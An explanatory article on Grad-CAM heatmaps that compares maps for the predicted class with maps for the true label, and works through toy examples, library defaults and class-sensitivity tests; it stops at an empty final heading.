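# Choosing the target class for Grad-CAM: the predicted class or the true label

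## How Grad-CAM turns a chosen class into a heatmap

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which parts of an image support a particular class in an image classifier's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Grad-CAM*. It produces a heatmap that people usually view as a coloured layer over the original image. Each heatmap is for one class, which the user or the software has to choose. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM can draw a map for "boxer", "tiger cat" or "airliner". The usual candidates are the class that the network predicted and the class that the dataset records as correct. These differ only when the network is wrong, in which case each has its own map.

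### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier outputs one score for each class. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one channel, and the channel's grid of activations for a given image is called a feature map. A high value in a cell means, roughly, that the pattern this channel responds to is present at that place in the image.

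Feature maps in the late layers are coarse. MobileNetV2, the network in ELI5's *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM*, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but its last convolutional layer produces 1,280 feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues still prefer the last convolutional layers because the channels there respond to meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and preserve information about where those features are.

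The rest of the network turns the feature maps into a raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function then makes all the scores positive and makes them sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{m} \exp(y^{m})}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit for class $c$, $p_c$ is its softmax probability, and the sum runs over every class $m$. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), the official example for the Keras library, runs a network on a picture of a dog and a cat and gets a logit of 4.61 for "chow" and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". This difference of 0.23 makes chow about a quarter more probable than Egyptian cat.

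The predicted class is the class with the highest score, here chow. The true label, or ground truth, is the class that the dataset records as correct for the image. It can be wrong, and the network does not receive it when classifying a picture. The target class is the class whose score Grad-CAM explains. The heatmap is called the predicted-class map when the target is the predicted class, and the true-class map when the target is the true label.

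### From a class to a map

The calculation starts with a target class $c$ and one pass of the image through the network, which yields the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of the chosen layer. Grad-CAM then takes the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. This gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if the activation in that cell went up slightly. Averaging it over the $Z$ cells of a feature map gives one weight per channel:

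$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \big(\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}\big)$$

A positive weight means that more of channel $k$'s pattern would raise the score for class $c$, and a negative weight means that it would lower it. Next comes a weighted sum of the feature maps, with a function called ReLU applied to the result, which replaces every negative number with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

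The result has as many cells as a single feature map, 14 by 14 for the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. To display it, the software rescales the values to between 0 and 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, colours it and lays it over the image. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes this post-processing as a standard operation that later papers simply adopted.

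ELI5 prints the small grid before enlargement. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "bull mastiff" as the target, 20 of the 49 cells are exactly zero, and the nine cells above 0.5 form a single three-by-three block over the dog. Each cell covers a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth contours of a finished heatmap come from interpolation and don't show finer detail from the network.

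The class enters these formulas only through the weights $\alpha_k^c$. The feature maps $A^k$ depend only on the image and the network, so they are the same for every target. Changing the target from "bull mastiff" to "tiger cat" in MobileNetV2 replaces the list of 1,280 weights but leaves the feature maps unchanged. Choosing the true label as the target therefore adds no information about the image and only determines which weights are used. Where no channel is active, the heatmap is zero for every class.

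Different weights can still give quite different pictures. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that Grad-CAM generalises. They drew maps for the five highest-scoring classes of one photograph whose true label was "dome". The map for "dome" covers the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace" covers the long flat part below.

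### CAM, where the map adds up to the score

CAM works only for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map into a single number (global average pooling), and one linear layer turns those averages into logits. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the later layers of networks such as VGGnet and train them again to get this form. MobileNetV2 has it already. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that the linear layer gives to channel $k$ for class $c$, the class activation map is

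$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

and the logit is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + b^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) + b^c$$

where $b^c$ is the bias, a constant that the linear layer adds for each class. The map therefore averages to the logit, apart from the bias. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and pool by summing, so in their notation the map sums to the logit.)

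The logit multiplies each cell of feature map $k$ by $w_k^c / Z$, so its gradient with respect to every cell is $w_k^c / Z$. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the cells, so its weight $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c / Z$. The Grad-CAM map before ReLU is therefore the CAM map divided by $Z$, and the rescaling removes this constant. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix.

For example, suppose a network has two channels, a grid of four cells, and two classes, "dog" and "cat". The weights for "dog" are 3 and −1, the weights for "cat" are −1 and 1, and there is no bias.

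| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for dog | CAM for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The bottom row of the last two columns shows the logits, 2.5 for dog and −0.5 for cat. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 95% for dog and 5% for cat.

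In a network like this one, the map before ReLU is an exact breakdown of the score by location. The breakdown is no longer exact when several more layers stand between the feature maps and the logits, as in VGG-16. The gradient can then differ from cell to cell and from image to image, so averaging it loses information. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting weights a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network, meaning an approximation.

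### What ReLU and rescaling throw away

ReLU discards the evidence against the class. In the table, the largest number in the cat's map by absolute value is the −4 at the top left, where the pattern in channel 1 counts against "cat". ReLU changes it to zero, the same value as the two cells where nothing was active. A dark area in a finished heatmap can therefore mean either evidence against the class or no activity.

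Selvaraju and colleagues applied ReLU because they wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they expected negative areas to belong to other objects in the picture. They also tested its effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the brightest part of each map and comparing it with the annotated object. The error was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without. This test measures localisation, meaning how well a map covers the annotated object. It doesn't measure faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what drives the network's output, and removing negative evidence may well make a map less faithful. The same paper shows that flipping the sign of the gradients produces a map of what counts against the class. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks, doesn't apply ReLU by default, so it returns both positive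 and negative values.

Rescaling discards the strength of the evidence. The dog's map peaks at 12 and the cat's at 2, but after the software divides each map by its own maximum, both peak at 1. The cat's corner then looks as bright as the dog's, even though the network assigned the cat a very low probability. Only a map with no positive values stays dark.

Real networks behave in the same way. In ELI5's photograph the network gives "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.81 and "tiger cat" 0.0048, and yet the tiger-cat map lights up the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues went much further. They altered a picture of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly, until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. "Boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still found the two animals. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which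 is fair as far as location goes. But it also means that nobody could tell from the boxer map that the network had abandoned the boxer. (The collapse in probability shows only that the airliner logit ended up some 46 units above the boxer logit. The boxer logit itself may have changed much less.)

A heatmap can have a bright patch even when the chosen class is not in the picture. Carpentries Incubator's *Explainability methods*, a teaching lesson, computes the map for an unrelated class on another dog-and-cat photograph, and the cat lights up. The lesson concludes that the network perceives cats and street signs similarly. That seems too strong, since rescaling makes even very weak positive evidence bright. The lesson also calls this class "street sign" in one place and "crossword puzzle" in another, and a student could not tell from the heatmap which name is right.

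Rescaling removes information about strength, so without the scores, a reader comparing two maps can see where the evidence lies but not how much of it there is. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a class as absent if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold, which only works if the maps keep their original scale. A simpler remedy is to print the score next to each map, as Zhou and colleagues did for the dome and the palace.

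### Where software makes the choice

Many people who use Grad-CAM never choose a target class, because the software has a default. The widely used PyTorch package, pytorch-grad-cam, defaults to the highest-scoring category for each image in a batch, according to its *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*. fchollet's Keras code, ELI5 and InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, have the same default. So does MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit, according to its *Visualizations* documentation.

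Defaulting to the true label is rarer, partly because a function that receives only a network and an image has no label to use. Tools that read from a labelled dataset can offer the option. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, part of a toolbox for recognising actions in video, has a `use_labels` switch that computes the heatmap from the true label's score. The switch is off by default, so here too the user gets the map for the predicted class.

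Two of the tools require the user to choose the target class. Captum requires a target for any network with more than one output per image. MATLAB's *gradCAM* function requires either a class or a function that selects a score. The example in the MathWorks documentation first classifies the image and then passes the predicted label to *gradCAM*, so anyone who copies it gets a map for the predicted class.

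The original Grad-CAM method differentiates the logit of the chosen class, whereas some software differentiates the softmax probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

| Tool | Target class if the user names none | Score that the map explains |
|---|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | Predicted class, separately for each image | The network's output for the class |
| fchollet (Keras example) | Predicted class | Logit; the example removes softmax first |
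| ELI5 | Predicted class | The network's output, so a probability if the network ends in softmax |
| InterpretDL | Predicted class | Softmax probability |
| OpenMMLab (video toolbox) | Predicted class, with a switch for the true label | Logit |
| Captum | No default for networks with several outputs | The network's output for the class |
| MathWorks (MATLAB) | No default | Output of the network's final layer, unless the user names another |

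MONAI's default rescaling reverses the usual scale, giving the strongest evidence the value 0 and the weakest the value 1. A user who doesn't know this will mistake the weakest evidence for the strongest.

Defaulting to the predicted class is sensible for a single image, but when someone compares several images, the heatmaps may be for different classes. If the images share a true label, each misclassified one gets a heatmap for some other class, and the heatmap doesn't show which class was used. The same can happen with two networks and one image. ELI5's tutorial compares MobileNetV2 with NASNet on the dog-and-cat photograph and names no target for either. If the two networks rank different classes first, part of the difference between the heatmaps comes from the change of target.

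## What the predicted-class map and the true-class map each show

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a bowl as a mug. Call the predicted class P (here "mug") and the true label T (here "bowl"). Someone looking into the mistake might want to know any of four things:

- Why P? Which parts of the image supported "mug"?
- What evidence for T did the network register? Which parts supported "bowl", even though "bowl" lost?
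- Why P rather than T? What put "mug" ahead of "bowl"?
- What counts against a class? Which parts of the image lowered its score?

The predicted-class map shows the evidence for the predicted class, P, and the true-class map shows the evidence for the true class, T. Neither map alone can explain why P scored higher than T, because that depends on how the two scores compare. Ordinary Grad-CAM also can't show evidence against a class, because ReLU removes it. The maps are easy to confuse because they all look like a coloured patch on a photograph.

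### A bowl that the network classifies as a mug

The example network has no biases and ends, as CAM requires, with global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Its last convolutional layer has three channels, which respond to rims, handles and bases. The image has four positions, a to d. The handle channel responds at c, perhaps because a fold in the tablecloth looks like a handle.

| Channel | a | b | c | d | Average | Weight for mug | Weight for bowl | Weight for spoon |
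|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Handle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Base | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

These weights give the following maps, before ReLU and rescaling:

| Class | a | b | c | d | Logit (average of the map) | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 62% |
| Bowl | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 37% |
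| Spoon | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

In the mug map, half of the support for "mug" comes from the supposed handle at c, and the rest comes from the rim at a and b. The bowl map shows that the network also found a good deal of evidence for "bowl", most of it at a, where the rim and base coincide.

Position b has the value 4 in both maps, so it helps explain the mug logit but not why "mug" beat "bowl". If b went blank, both logits would fall by 1, to 3 and 2.5, and the lead would still be 0.5. The handle at c adds 2 to the mug logit and nothing to the bowl logit, while a and d together add 1 to the mug logit and 2.5 to the bowl logit. So "mug" gains 2 at c, loses 1.5 at a and d, and wins by 0.5. A person who saw only the mug map would rightly pick out c as the brightest spot, but could not tell that a favours "bowl" or that b favours neither.

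Subtracting one map from the other makes this comparison position by position, but it must be done before rescaling. Rescaling divides the mug map by 8 and the bowl map by 7, so position b becomes 0.50 in the mug map and 0.57 in the bowl map. It then seems to favour "bowl" slightly, although it supports both classes equally. Rescaling also distorts comparisons between images. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) gives an example where the map for "dog" is brighter on a picture of a cat than on a correctly classified picture of a dog.

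### What counts against a class

When Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients to see evidence against a class, the weights change sign too, and the map becomes

$$N^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU now keeps only the cells where the original weighted sum was negative, so a cell can be bright in the ordinary map or the negated one, but not both. In the example, the negated map for "spoon" is (0, 0, 4, 0), so the handle counts against "spoon".

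Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations. They claim that removing whatever lies in the bright regions would make the network more confident in the chosen class. That holds in this example, where removing the handle activation raises the spoon logit from 0 to 1 and the spoon probability from 1% to about 6%. But the map concerns only the logit. The probability could still fall if the same removal raised another class's logit by more.

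The negated maps for "mug" and "bowl" are both completely dark because neither class has a negative value anywhere. Looking for evidence against the true label, "bowl", therefore doesn't explain why it lost, since nothing in the image counts against it. "Bowl" lost because the handle supported "mug", and the handle appears only in the mug map.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, go further and treat the negated map as the answer to "What if not P?" They take its bright regions to be the ones the network would have used if the object behind its decision had been absent. In their example, a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat, the negated map for "bull mastiff" highlights the cat, so the network would presumably have used the cat instead.

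The mug example shows why this doesn't hold in general. Clearing positions a, b and c removes everything that supported "mug". Only the base at d is left, and "bowl" now has the highest logit, at 0.75 against 0 for each of the other classes. The prediction now depends on d alone, but the negated map for "mug" is dark there, as it is everywhere else. Evidence for another class shows up in the negated map only if it also lowers the score of P. In a photograph of two animals it may often do so, which would explain why the reading looks right there.

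In a second example, AlRegib and Prabhushankar trained a network to recognise four kinds of structure in seismic images, and drew the negated map for an image that it classified as a geological fault. The map highlighted horizons, the boundaries between rock layers, and they concluded that the network would have classified the image as "horizons" without the fault. But the formula contains only the logit for "fault", so the map can show that the horizons counted against "fault" but not which class would have won instead. To find that out, someone would have to alter the image and run the network again.

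Even a map that keeps its negative values leaves out the effect of absent concepts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study what they call encoded absences. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. The spoon score in the example behaves like this because its weight on the handle channel is −1. On the bowl photograph, the handle channel is active and the effect is visible as −4. On a photograph of a spoon with nothing resembling a mug's handle, the channel is inactive and contributes zero everywhere, so no map of that photograph can show that the absence of a handle keeps the spoon score from dropping.

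Hesse and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny hand-built network whose output rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. On a sequence with only left-to-right motion, a standard attribution map highlights that motion but does not show that the absence of right-to-left motion also mattered. They note that the target class is usually either the prediction or the ground truth, and the limitation applies to both. They propose computing the map for a class on images of other classes, where the concept that lowers the output does appear, and looking for negative values. The predicted-class map of a misclassified image is already such a map, since it is computed for "mug" on a picture of a bowl, for example, but Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the negative values.

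### Why the true-class map is not what the network "would do"

People often describe the true-class map as showing what the network would do, or where it would look, if it had to give the right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues use similar language. They applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covers the red lower part of the hydrant. They write that "when forced to answer" yellow, the model concentrates on the yellow cap.

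The choice of target class affects only the weights Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps. The forward pass has already fixed the feature maps themselves, the logits and the network's answer. The map for "yellow" shows which parts of the picture contributed to the "yellow" score in that pass.

The bowl map makes the same point in numbers. It averages to 3.5, and 3.5 is the score with which "bowl" lost. All the support in the map is support that the network had already counted when it chose "mug". (In a network like VGG-16 the map only approximates that support, but it still describes the same forward pass.)

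The true-class map also doesn't reliably show what would have produced the right answer. The easiest way to change the prediction from "mug" to "bowl" is to weaken the handle activation at c. Once it drops from 4 to below 3, the mug logit falls below 3.5 and the prediction becomes "bowl". But the bowl map is zero at c. It is brightest at a, and covering a increases the lead of "mug" from 0.5 to 1.25.

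A bright cell in the map means that a supporting pattern is already there. In networks that end like this one, it doesn't show where adding more of the pattern would raise the class score most, because the gradient for a channel is the same at every position. An extra unit of base activation raises the bowl logit by 0.375 whether it appears at a, where the bowl map is brightest, or at c, where it is dark. The positive areas of these maps therefore don't identify the pixels whose intensity should go up to raise the class score, which is how Selvaraju and colleagues describe them.

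Finding out what would change the decision requires a method that changes something and checks the result. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, define the task this way: given an image that the network assigns to class c, how could the image change so that the network would output a different class c′? They take a second image that the network already assigns to c′ and copy parts of it into the first. The copying happens in the feature maps:

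$$f(I^*) = (1-\mathbf{a})\circ f(I) + \mathbf{a}\circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ and $f(I')$ are the feature maps of the two images, with all channels at one position treated as a single cell. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, the matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of the second image into any order, and $\circ$ means multiplication cell by cell. The aim is to change the decision with as few replacements as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so Goyal and colleagues use a greedy search. They try every pair of cells, keep the one replacement that raises the log-probability of c′ the most, and repeat until the predicted class changes. A 7 by 7 grid requires up to 2,401 trials per replacement, each running the later part of the network again.

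In the mug example, changing only position c is enough to change the prediction to "bowl". Copying an inactive cell from another picture of a bowl into c removes the handle, and "bowl" then wins by 3.5 to 2. However, c is the only position where the true-class map shows nothing.

Goyal and colleagues give a similar example with birds. For a picture that the network classifies as a crested auklet, an ordinary attribution map might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak, but a red-faced cormorant shares many of these features. Their method singles out the beak, which would have to look different for the network to classify the bird as a cormorant. They count Grad-CAM among the methods that do not consider alternative decisions, which is fair for a single map.

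More recent methods generate a new picture instead of copying cells. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025), a heatmap only selects the region to edit. An adversarial attack on the classifier and an image generator then produce the altered version. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) restricts the changes to a chosen region, such as a bird's head, which the user can also mark by hand, because changes scattered over the whole image can mislead people about what mattered. Both methods get evidence about what the network would do by running it on an altered image, which Grad-CAM does not do.

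### Where the true label fits among the questions people ask

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of the questions behind such heatmaps, which are often called saliency maps. It has two dimensions. The first, the reference frame, is whether an explanation concerns a class by itself (pointwise) or compares it with an alternative (contrastive). The second, granularity, is whether the question is about a single class or a group of classes.

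| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are possible too, such as "Why sports car and not other cars?"

"Why P?" and "Why P rather than T?" both fit in this table. Evidence for an unpredicted true label does not, because Elisha and colleagues define a pointwise explanation as one that highlights support for the predicted class. In their experiments, class A is always the network's top prediction, and class B is the highest-scoring other class from the same group. The true label of a misclassified image is therefore included only if it happens to be class B, and then only as a contrast to the prediction. They also treat the highest-scoring classes as the ground truth, so no prediction counts as an error. Their notation allows a map for any class, so the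 gap is in the definitions rather than the technique. The table also has no cell for evidence against a class.

Granularity is helpful for understanding errors, however. In the mug example, the rim is weak evidence for telling a mug from a bowl but good evidence for "some kind of vessel", which the network got right. Position b should be informative to someone who asks "why a vessel?", but it is irrelevant to someone who asks "why a mug and not a bowl?"

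AlRegib and Prabhushankar raise a possible objection to maps for unpredicted classes. For a picture of a dog and a cat, they consider "Why bluejay?" acceptable, because the network has learned that class, but irrelevant, because the picture contains no bluejay. They would rather ask "Why bull mastiff, rather than bluejay?" This objection usually doesn't apply to the true label, since the bowl is in the photograph. But "Why bowl?" wrongly implies that the network predicted "bowl", so it is more accurate to ask what evidence for "bowl" the network detected.

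### Cai's argument for the predicted class

Cai makes the most explicit case for using the predicted class. In a comparison of several CAM methods on the labeled ImageNet validation set, Cai could have targeted the true label but chose the predicted class and gave three reasons.

One view is that an explanation should show how the model reached its decision, whether or not the decision was correct. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 network classified a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead", the predicted class, highlights the tail, so a user might infer that the tail looks like a hammerhead's.

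The hammerhead map is the right one for answering "why P?", and a map for "tiger shark" couldn't replace it. But the model predicts the class with the highest score, so its decision depends on the losing scores as much as on the winning one. The hammerhead map can't show whether the tail also supported "tiger shark". If it did, the tail would be like position b and wouldn't explain the error. Cai's maps explain a score that partly takes rival classes into account, but they still include some shared evidence. The user's inference about the tail is a reasonable guess, and the map for the true label could help check it.

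This matters most in debugging, which Cai names as one purpose of explaining incorrect predictions. A developer who wants to fix the mug error needs to know whether the network missed the evidence for "bowl" or registered it and gave more weight to something else. The developer can't tell which from the predicted-class map. If the base channel had not responded at all, the mug map would still be (4, 4, 8, 0), because "mug" gives the base a weight of zero. The bowl map would change from (7, 4, 0, 3) to (4, 4, 0, 0), and the bowl logit would fall from 3.5 to 2. In the original case, the developer should probably look at the false handle. In the altered case, the network also fails to detect the base, and more pictures of bowls from that angle might help. Only the true-class map hints at this second fault, and the developer still has to notice that the map is dark where the photograph shows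 a base.

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for both the correct and the predicted class of images that VGG-16 got wrong. For one image, the network predicted "sandbar", but the map for the true label still highlighted the volcano.

Cai's second reason is that targeting the true label mixes the classifier's accuracy into a test of the explanation method. This is a serious concern when ranking explanation methods across a whole dataset, but not when debugging one classifier, because the developer keeps the method fixed and is studying the classifier's mistakes. Targets other than the predicted class can be informative for some questions. Cai grants that using the true label is reasonable when the network is consistently accurate and the test is whether a method finds the corresponding evidence in the image. Cai also draws maps for "yellow lady's slipper", the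 least likely class for a picture of a dog and a cat, to check that a method doesn't highlight the animals.

The last reason to use the predicted class is that a deployed system often has no label, so users can't choose the true-class map until someone finds out the right answer. A doctor who disagrees with the prediction could ask for the map of the diagnosis they suspect, but that suspicion might be wrong. During development, either map can be chosen because the validation and test images have labels.

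Developers don't always use both maps. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) describes a network that sorts retinal scans into four categories. Its Grad-CAM analysis covers four correct and four incorrect test cases, all with the true label CNV (choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels beneath the retina). All eight maps explain the predicted class, so the maps for the four errors show support for the wrong category that the network predicted. The true labels were known, and a CNV map for each error would have needed only one more backward pass. Together with the CNV score, that map could have indicated whether the network had detected signs of the disease but given more weight to evidence for another category, or had detected hardly any.

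## Whether the map changes when the target class changes

Drawing a map for the true label as well as the predicted class only helps if the two maps differ. Class sensitivity is how much a method's map changes when the target class changes and the image, network and layer stay the same. In the mug example Grad-CAM is very class-sensitive, since the mug map is brightest at c and the bowl map is zero there. On real photographs the maps are often much more alike, and sometimes a reader couldn't tell them apart.

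### Why the maps for two classes can overlap

The feature maps are the same for every target class, so changing the target can change the Grad-CAM map only through the channel weights. Suppose the example network also had a class "cup", with weights of 0.9 for the rim, 1.8 for the handle and 0.1 for the base. Its map would be (3.8, 3.6, 7.2, 0.2), compared with (4, 4, 8, 0) for "mug". After rescaling, the two maps would differ by less than 0.03 at every position.

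Real classifiers contain such pairs. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of different classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. The similarity was low for most pairs of classes but high for a few. One of the similar pairs is the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body is evidence for both.

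Even quite different weights can produce similar maps. If a photograph shows a single object, most of the active channels may respond in the same few cells, and the map for any high-scoring class will then be bright there. Whether the map changes also depends on the layer. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues point out in *There and Back Again* (2020) that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, so every location gets the same weights. If a layer's channels respond to dogs and cats alike, the map can't separate the two. In their VGG-16 example, the map for "tiger cat" makes sense only at the last convolutional layer.

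Maps can also overlap for a reason that has no effect on the prediction. Adding 10 to the rim weight of every class in the original example gives these maps:

| Class | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 44 | 44 | 8 | 0 |
| Bowl | 47 | 44 | 0 | 3 |
| Spoon | 42 | 42 | −4 | 0 |

All three maps are now brightest on the rim, but every logit has risen by 20, so the softmax probabilities are unchanged. Ordinary training doesn't push the weights in this direction, so the effect is probably small in practice. Still, similar maps don't prove that the network has trouble telling the classes apart.

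### Early tests on images with two objects

Selvaraju and colleagues presented class sensitivity as one of Grad-CAM's main advantages. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, their map for each class covers only that animal. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and drops negative gradients along the way, gives almost the same picture for both classes.

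They also tested whether people could see the difference. They took photographs with exactly two annotated categories and made a visualisation for each category, using VGG-16 and an older network, AlexNet. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two categories each visualisation depicted. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation picture to add fine detail. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. With Deconvolution, another pixel-level method, they were right in 53.33% of cases when it was used alone and 61.23% when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

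The study covered 90 pairs of an image and a category, with nine ratings each, so 61.23% is 496 correct answers out of 810. Guessing between two categories would give about 50%, so the best methods beat guessing by only 11 percentage points. The workers never saw a plain Grad-CAM heatmap. The images also made the task easier, because two different objects usually occupy different parts of a photograph. When a network mistakes a bowl for a mug, both classes relate to the same object.

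### The CASE diagnostic

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, set a harder test, in which the two classes are the ones that the network ranks first and second for an image. (CASE is also the name of their own mapping method, which contrasts the target class with classes that the network often confuses with it.) They draw one map for each class and select the brightest 5% of pixels in each. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sets of pixels, the overlap is

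$$F = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they have no pixels in common. Two random sets would share about 5% of their pixels.

For each network, Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation images and kept only those that the network classified correctly. They then ran a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap lies from 50% and checks whether the low overlaps outweigh the high ones. The null hypothesis is that the median overlap is at least 50%. A method passes if the test rejects this hypothesis at p < 0.05. For networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had these results:

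| Network | Layer | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | Last convolutional layer | < 0.0001 | Pass |
| DenseNet-201 | Last normalisation layer | 1 | Fail |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Main test layer | 0.8734 | Fail |
| ResNet-50 | Main test layer | 1 | Fail |
| VGG-19 | Main test layer | 1 | Fail |

Among related methods, Grad-CAM++ failed the main test only on ResNet-50, Score-CAM failed only on VGG-19, and LayerCAM failed on both. Only the contrastive CASE method passed on every network.

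### How much a failed test shows

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that it is true, and it certainly doesn't prove that two maps are identical. The ConvNeXt result is compatible with a median slightly above or slightly below 50%. A p-value of 1 is more informative. In a one-sided test it means that the overlaps lie mostly on the other side, so a test in the opposite direction would have rejected. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, then, the brightest regions for the two classes typically share more than half their pixels. (Strictly, the Wilcoxon test is about the median only if the overlaps are spread symmetrically around it, which they need not be.)

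Williamson and colleagues call the 50% threshold lenient. On a 7 by 7 grid, 5% of the image is about two and a half cells. In an image 224 pixels wide, two round patches of that size share half their area when their centres are about 23 pixels apart, which is less than the width of one cell. A small shift of the peak is therefore enough to pass, but Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 did not pass. This is good evidence that the two maps usually peak in the same place, though they may still differ in the other 95% of the image.

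A method may also pass despite producing poor maps. Score-CAM passes on ResNet-50 with p < 0.0001, but Williamson and colleagues remark that its maps are often visually identical or absent in their ResNet examples. A blank map may pass because it has no bright region to share. Measuring the distance between maps has a similar problem. According to *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), deep Taylor decomposition gives almost the same map for two classes whose logits have the same sign. If only one logit is negative, that class's map is zero everywhere and the distance is large, even though the blank map shows nothing about the class.

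### Why DenseNet passes at one layer and fails at another

Williamson and colleagues attribute the DenseNet result to channel sparsity. They count a channel as active if its average activation over the image exceeds 0.001. In DenseNet's last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels are active on average, compared with several hundred in the layers they used for the other networks. They argue that classes are easier to distinguish when a few selective channels are active than when many channels are shared between classes. Grad-CAM passes the test at DenseNet's last convolutional layer but fails it at the last normalisation layer, where about 1,050 channels are active, which seems to support their explanation.

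But these are counts, not proportions. The last convolutional layer of a standard DenseNet-201 has only 32 channels, so it can't have several hundred active ones. The normalisation layer has 1,920 channels, so 1,050 active ones is about 55%. Nearly 20 active channels out of 32 would be a similar proportion. The two layers also differ in ways other than sparsity, and nobody has varied sparsity alone.

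The mechanism also has a gap. Williamson and colleagues suggest that different channels become active for images of different classes, but their diagnostic computes both maps from one image, so the active channels are the same for both targets. Having few channels could still help for a different reason, since changing the weights might then easily change which channel dominates.

The layer change makes the pass harder to rely on. DenseNet joins the 32 feature maps of its last convolutional layer to 1,888 from earlier layers before it classifies the image. A map from the convolutional layer therefore leaves out most of the evidence, while the map that fails, from the normalisation layer, covers nearly all of it.

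Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with five random seeds, and Grad-CAM passed every time. They conclude that class sensitivity is a stable property of the architecture, but given the result at the other layer, it more likely depends on both the architecture and the layer.

### When overlap is faithful

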